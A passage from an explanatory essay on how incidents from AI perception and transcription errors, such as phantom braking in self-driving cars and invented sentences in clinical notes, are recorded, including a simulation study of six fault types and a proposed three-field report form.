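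| US medical device reports | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | No | If the tool is a device and the error is dangerous enough | The manufacturer's investigation |
| EU serious-incident reports | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | No | No | The provider's investigation |

The record of each event lacks something different. A complaint describes the effect of the needless stop but doesn't include the detector's output, which would help to show whether the cause was a phantom vehicle or a wrong speed limit in the map. In the clinic, the doctor's correction may remove the only visible trace of the error, so anyone who later reviews the patient's records will find an accurate note. A developer could find such deletions by comparing first drafts with final notes, but it would also need the recordings to tell which deleted sentences were false, because doctors delete true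 ones too.

### Six faults at one intersection

The best argument for grouping failures by effect is that engineers can test a car's response to bad information before they know all its possible causes. Nascimento and colleagues did this by altering the list of vehicles a simulated car received. A vehicle missing from the list might represent a weak network, a dirty lens or a software fault, but the planner receives the same wrong list in each case.

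The simulated car started 250 metres from a one-way street, where five other cars had right of way, and had to find a safe gap in the traffic. The perception software normally received every vehicle's true position from the simulator. In 9,661 of the 18,356 runs, the researchers introduced one of six faults. They varied how often each fault occurred, whether it was intermittent or permanent, and details such as which vehicle disappeared.

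They report the effect on collisions as an odds ratio. Odds are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision. If the risk were 1% without a fault, an odds ratio of 5.2 would raise it to about 5%.

| Fault | Odds ratio for a collision | Average loss of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 1.85 m |
| Positions rotated | 2.52 | 1.72 m |
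| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.81 | 1.11 m |
| Positions shifted | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

Clearance here is the smallest distance to another vehicle during the crossing. It averaged 8.62 metres without a fault, and all six faults reduced it significantly. Missed vehicles increased collisions the most but reduced clearance less than phantoms did, so the ranking of the faults depends on the measure. A regulator that counted only collisions would have less reason to worry about shifted positions than one that also counted close calls.

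These results help engineers design a planner or decide how much margin a car needs. They also allow fair comparisons between cars with different sensors. Nascimento and colleagues point out that engineers could use the method to study a new type of fault before anyone has found its cause.

But the type of fault alone does not predict its effect. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right gave an odds ratio of 7.23, while rotating them 25 degrees to the left had no significant effect. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle gave a ratio of 6.09, but doing the same with the third gave 0.24, which means fewer collisions than with no fault. Nascimento and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the particular layout and traffic.

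The layout affects the results for phantoms most. All the other vehicles were on the crossing street, so none could hit the simulated car from behind, which is the main danger of braking for a phantom. Runs in which the car stopped and never found a gap counted as free of accidents. The experiment's figures therefore can't show that missed vehicles are generally more than twice as dangerous as phantoms.

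### When grouping hides the remedy

Nascimento and colleagues call all six faults hallucinations, including missed vehicles and delays. NIST's term "confabulation" covers only false statements that a system actually makes. If an incident database put both terms under one heading, a search for hallucinations would return reports of cars that failed to detect something along with reports of chatbots that made something up.

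Counting missed and false detections together can also hide a change that a regulator would want to know about. Suppose a manufacturer lowers its detector's threshold and, over the same distance, missed detections fall from 20 to 10 while false detections rise from 20 to 30, making the cars brake needlessly more often. The total is still 40. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the harm from each kind of error, which can't be determined from the total.

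Even a single effect, such as unexpected braking, can need several remedies. Better training images might stop a car from braking for shadows, but they won't correct a map or fix Zoox's overreactions to cyclists who were really there. If a report listed only "unexpected braking," engineers at another company would not know which of these problems to look for in their own cars.

The same is true of the invented "takes warfarin". A speech detector might remove it if the recogniser wrote it during a long pause, but not if the transcript was right and a language model added the drug while summarising. The patient faces the same risk in both cases, so a rule about harm can treat them alike, but the developer needs a different fix for each.

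The people who choose a cause category in an incident report may have an interest in the answer. According to Land Line, the study by Cummings and Bauchwitz found that self-driving companies were quick to blame rear-end collisions on "inattentive following" by human drivers. That explanation may be correct in many crashes but still leave out why the robotaxi stopped. A researcher who expects phantom braking may also infer it from a report that mentions only a sudden stop.

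### A form with three fields

One solution would be a form with separate fields for the output, the suspected cause and the harm. None of the car or general AI schemes described above clearly works this way. Many medical device regulators already do part of this by using the codes of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which separate the problem with the device, the findings of the investigation and the effects on the patient. Investigators can also use the codes to record that the cause was not established.

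The two harmless events might look like this on such a form:

| Field | Needless stop | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Software reported a stationary vehicle for three seconds; video shows an empty lane | Draft note says "takes warfarin"; recording contains no such words |
| Suspected cause | Bridge shadow; the false detection recurred when engineers replayed the video | Unknown; the raw transcript has not yet been checked |
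| Harm | None; the nearest vehicle behind was 60 metres away | None; the doctor deleted the words before prescribing |

The output field would probably be the most valuable, because a company can often fill it in from its own logs without a theory of what went wrong. It would also help settle the dispute over robotaxi collisions. If the software had reported an obstacle before a sudden stop and the video showed none, the case would count as a false detection. If the software had reported no obstacle, investigators could look at the map or the planner instead.

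The cause field should allow "unknown", include the evidence for any suspected cause, and remain open to correction. A cause that engineers have reproduced deserves more weight than a guess from the driver or the company's lawyer. The harm field should also record what prevented an injury, such as a safe following distance or a doctor's correction, since the next event may lack that protection.

The main objection is the time that reporting would take. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes a company about two hours and that the whole scheme takes 19,208 hours a year. At two hours each, full reports on the 25,731 incidents that owners reported to Tesla in the phantom-braking case would have taken about 51,000 hours. A rule requiring every company to report every needless slowdown would overwhelm the people who write and read the reports, even if it covered only driver assistance.

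Sampling would take less work. A company could report monthly totals of harmless events, along with the distance its vehicles drove, and fill in the complete form for one in every hundred events, chosen at random. In the Tesla case, that would have meant about 257 full reports, or 515 hours of work. Random selection matters because companies would otherwise tend to investigate the events that had attracted complaints or news coverage. For the totals to be reliable, the cars would have to detect needless slowdowns themselves, for example by flagging every time a driver presses the accelerator to override automatic braking. That signal would miss cases where the driver waits instead, and would include some where the braking was justified.
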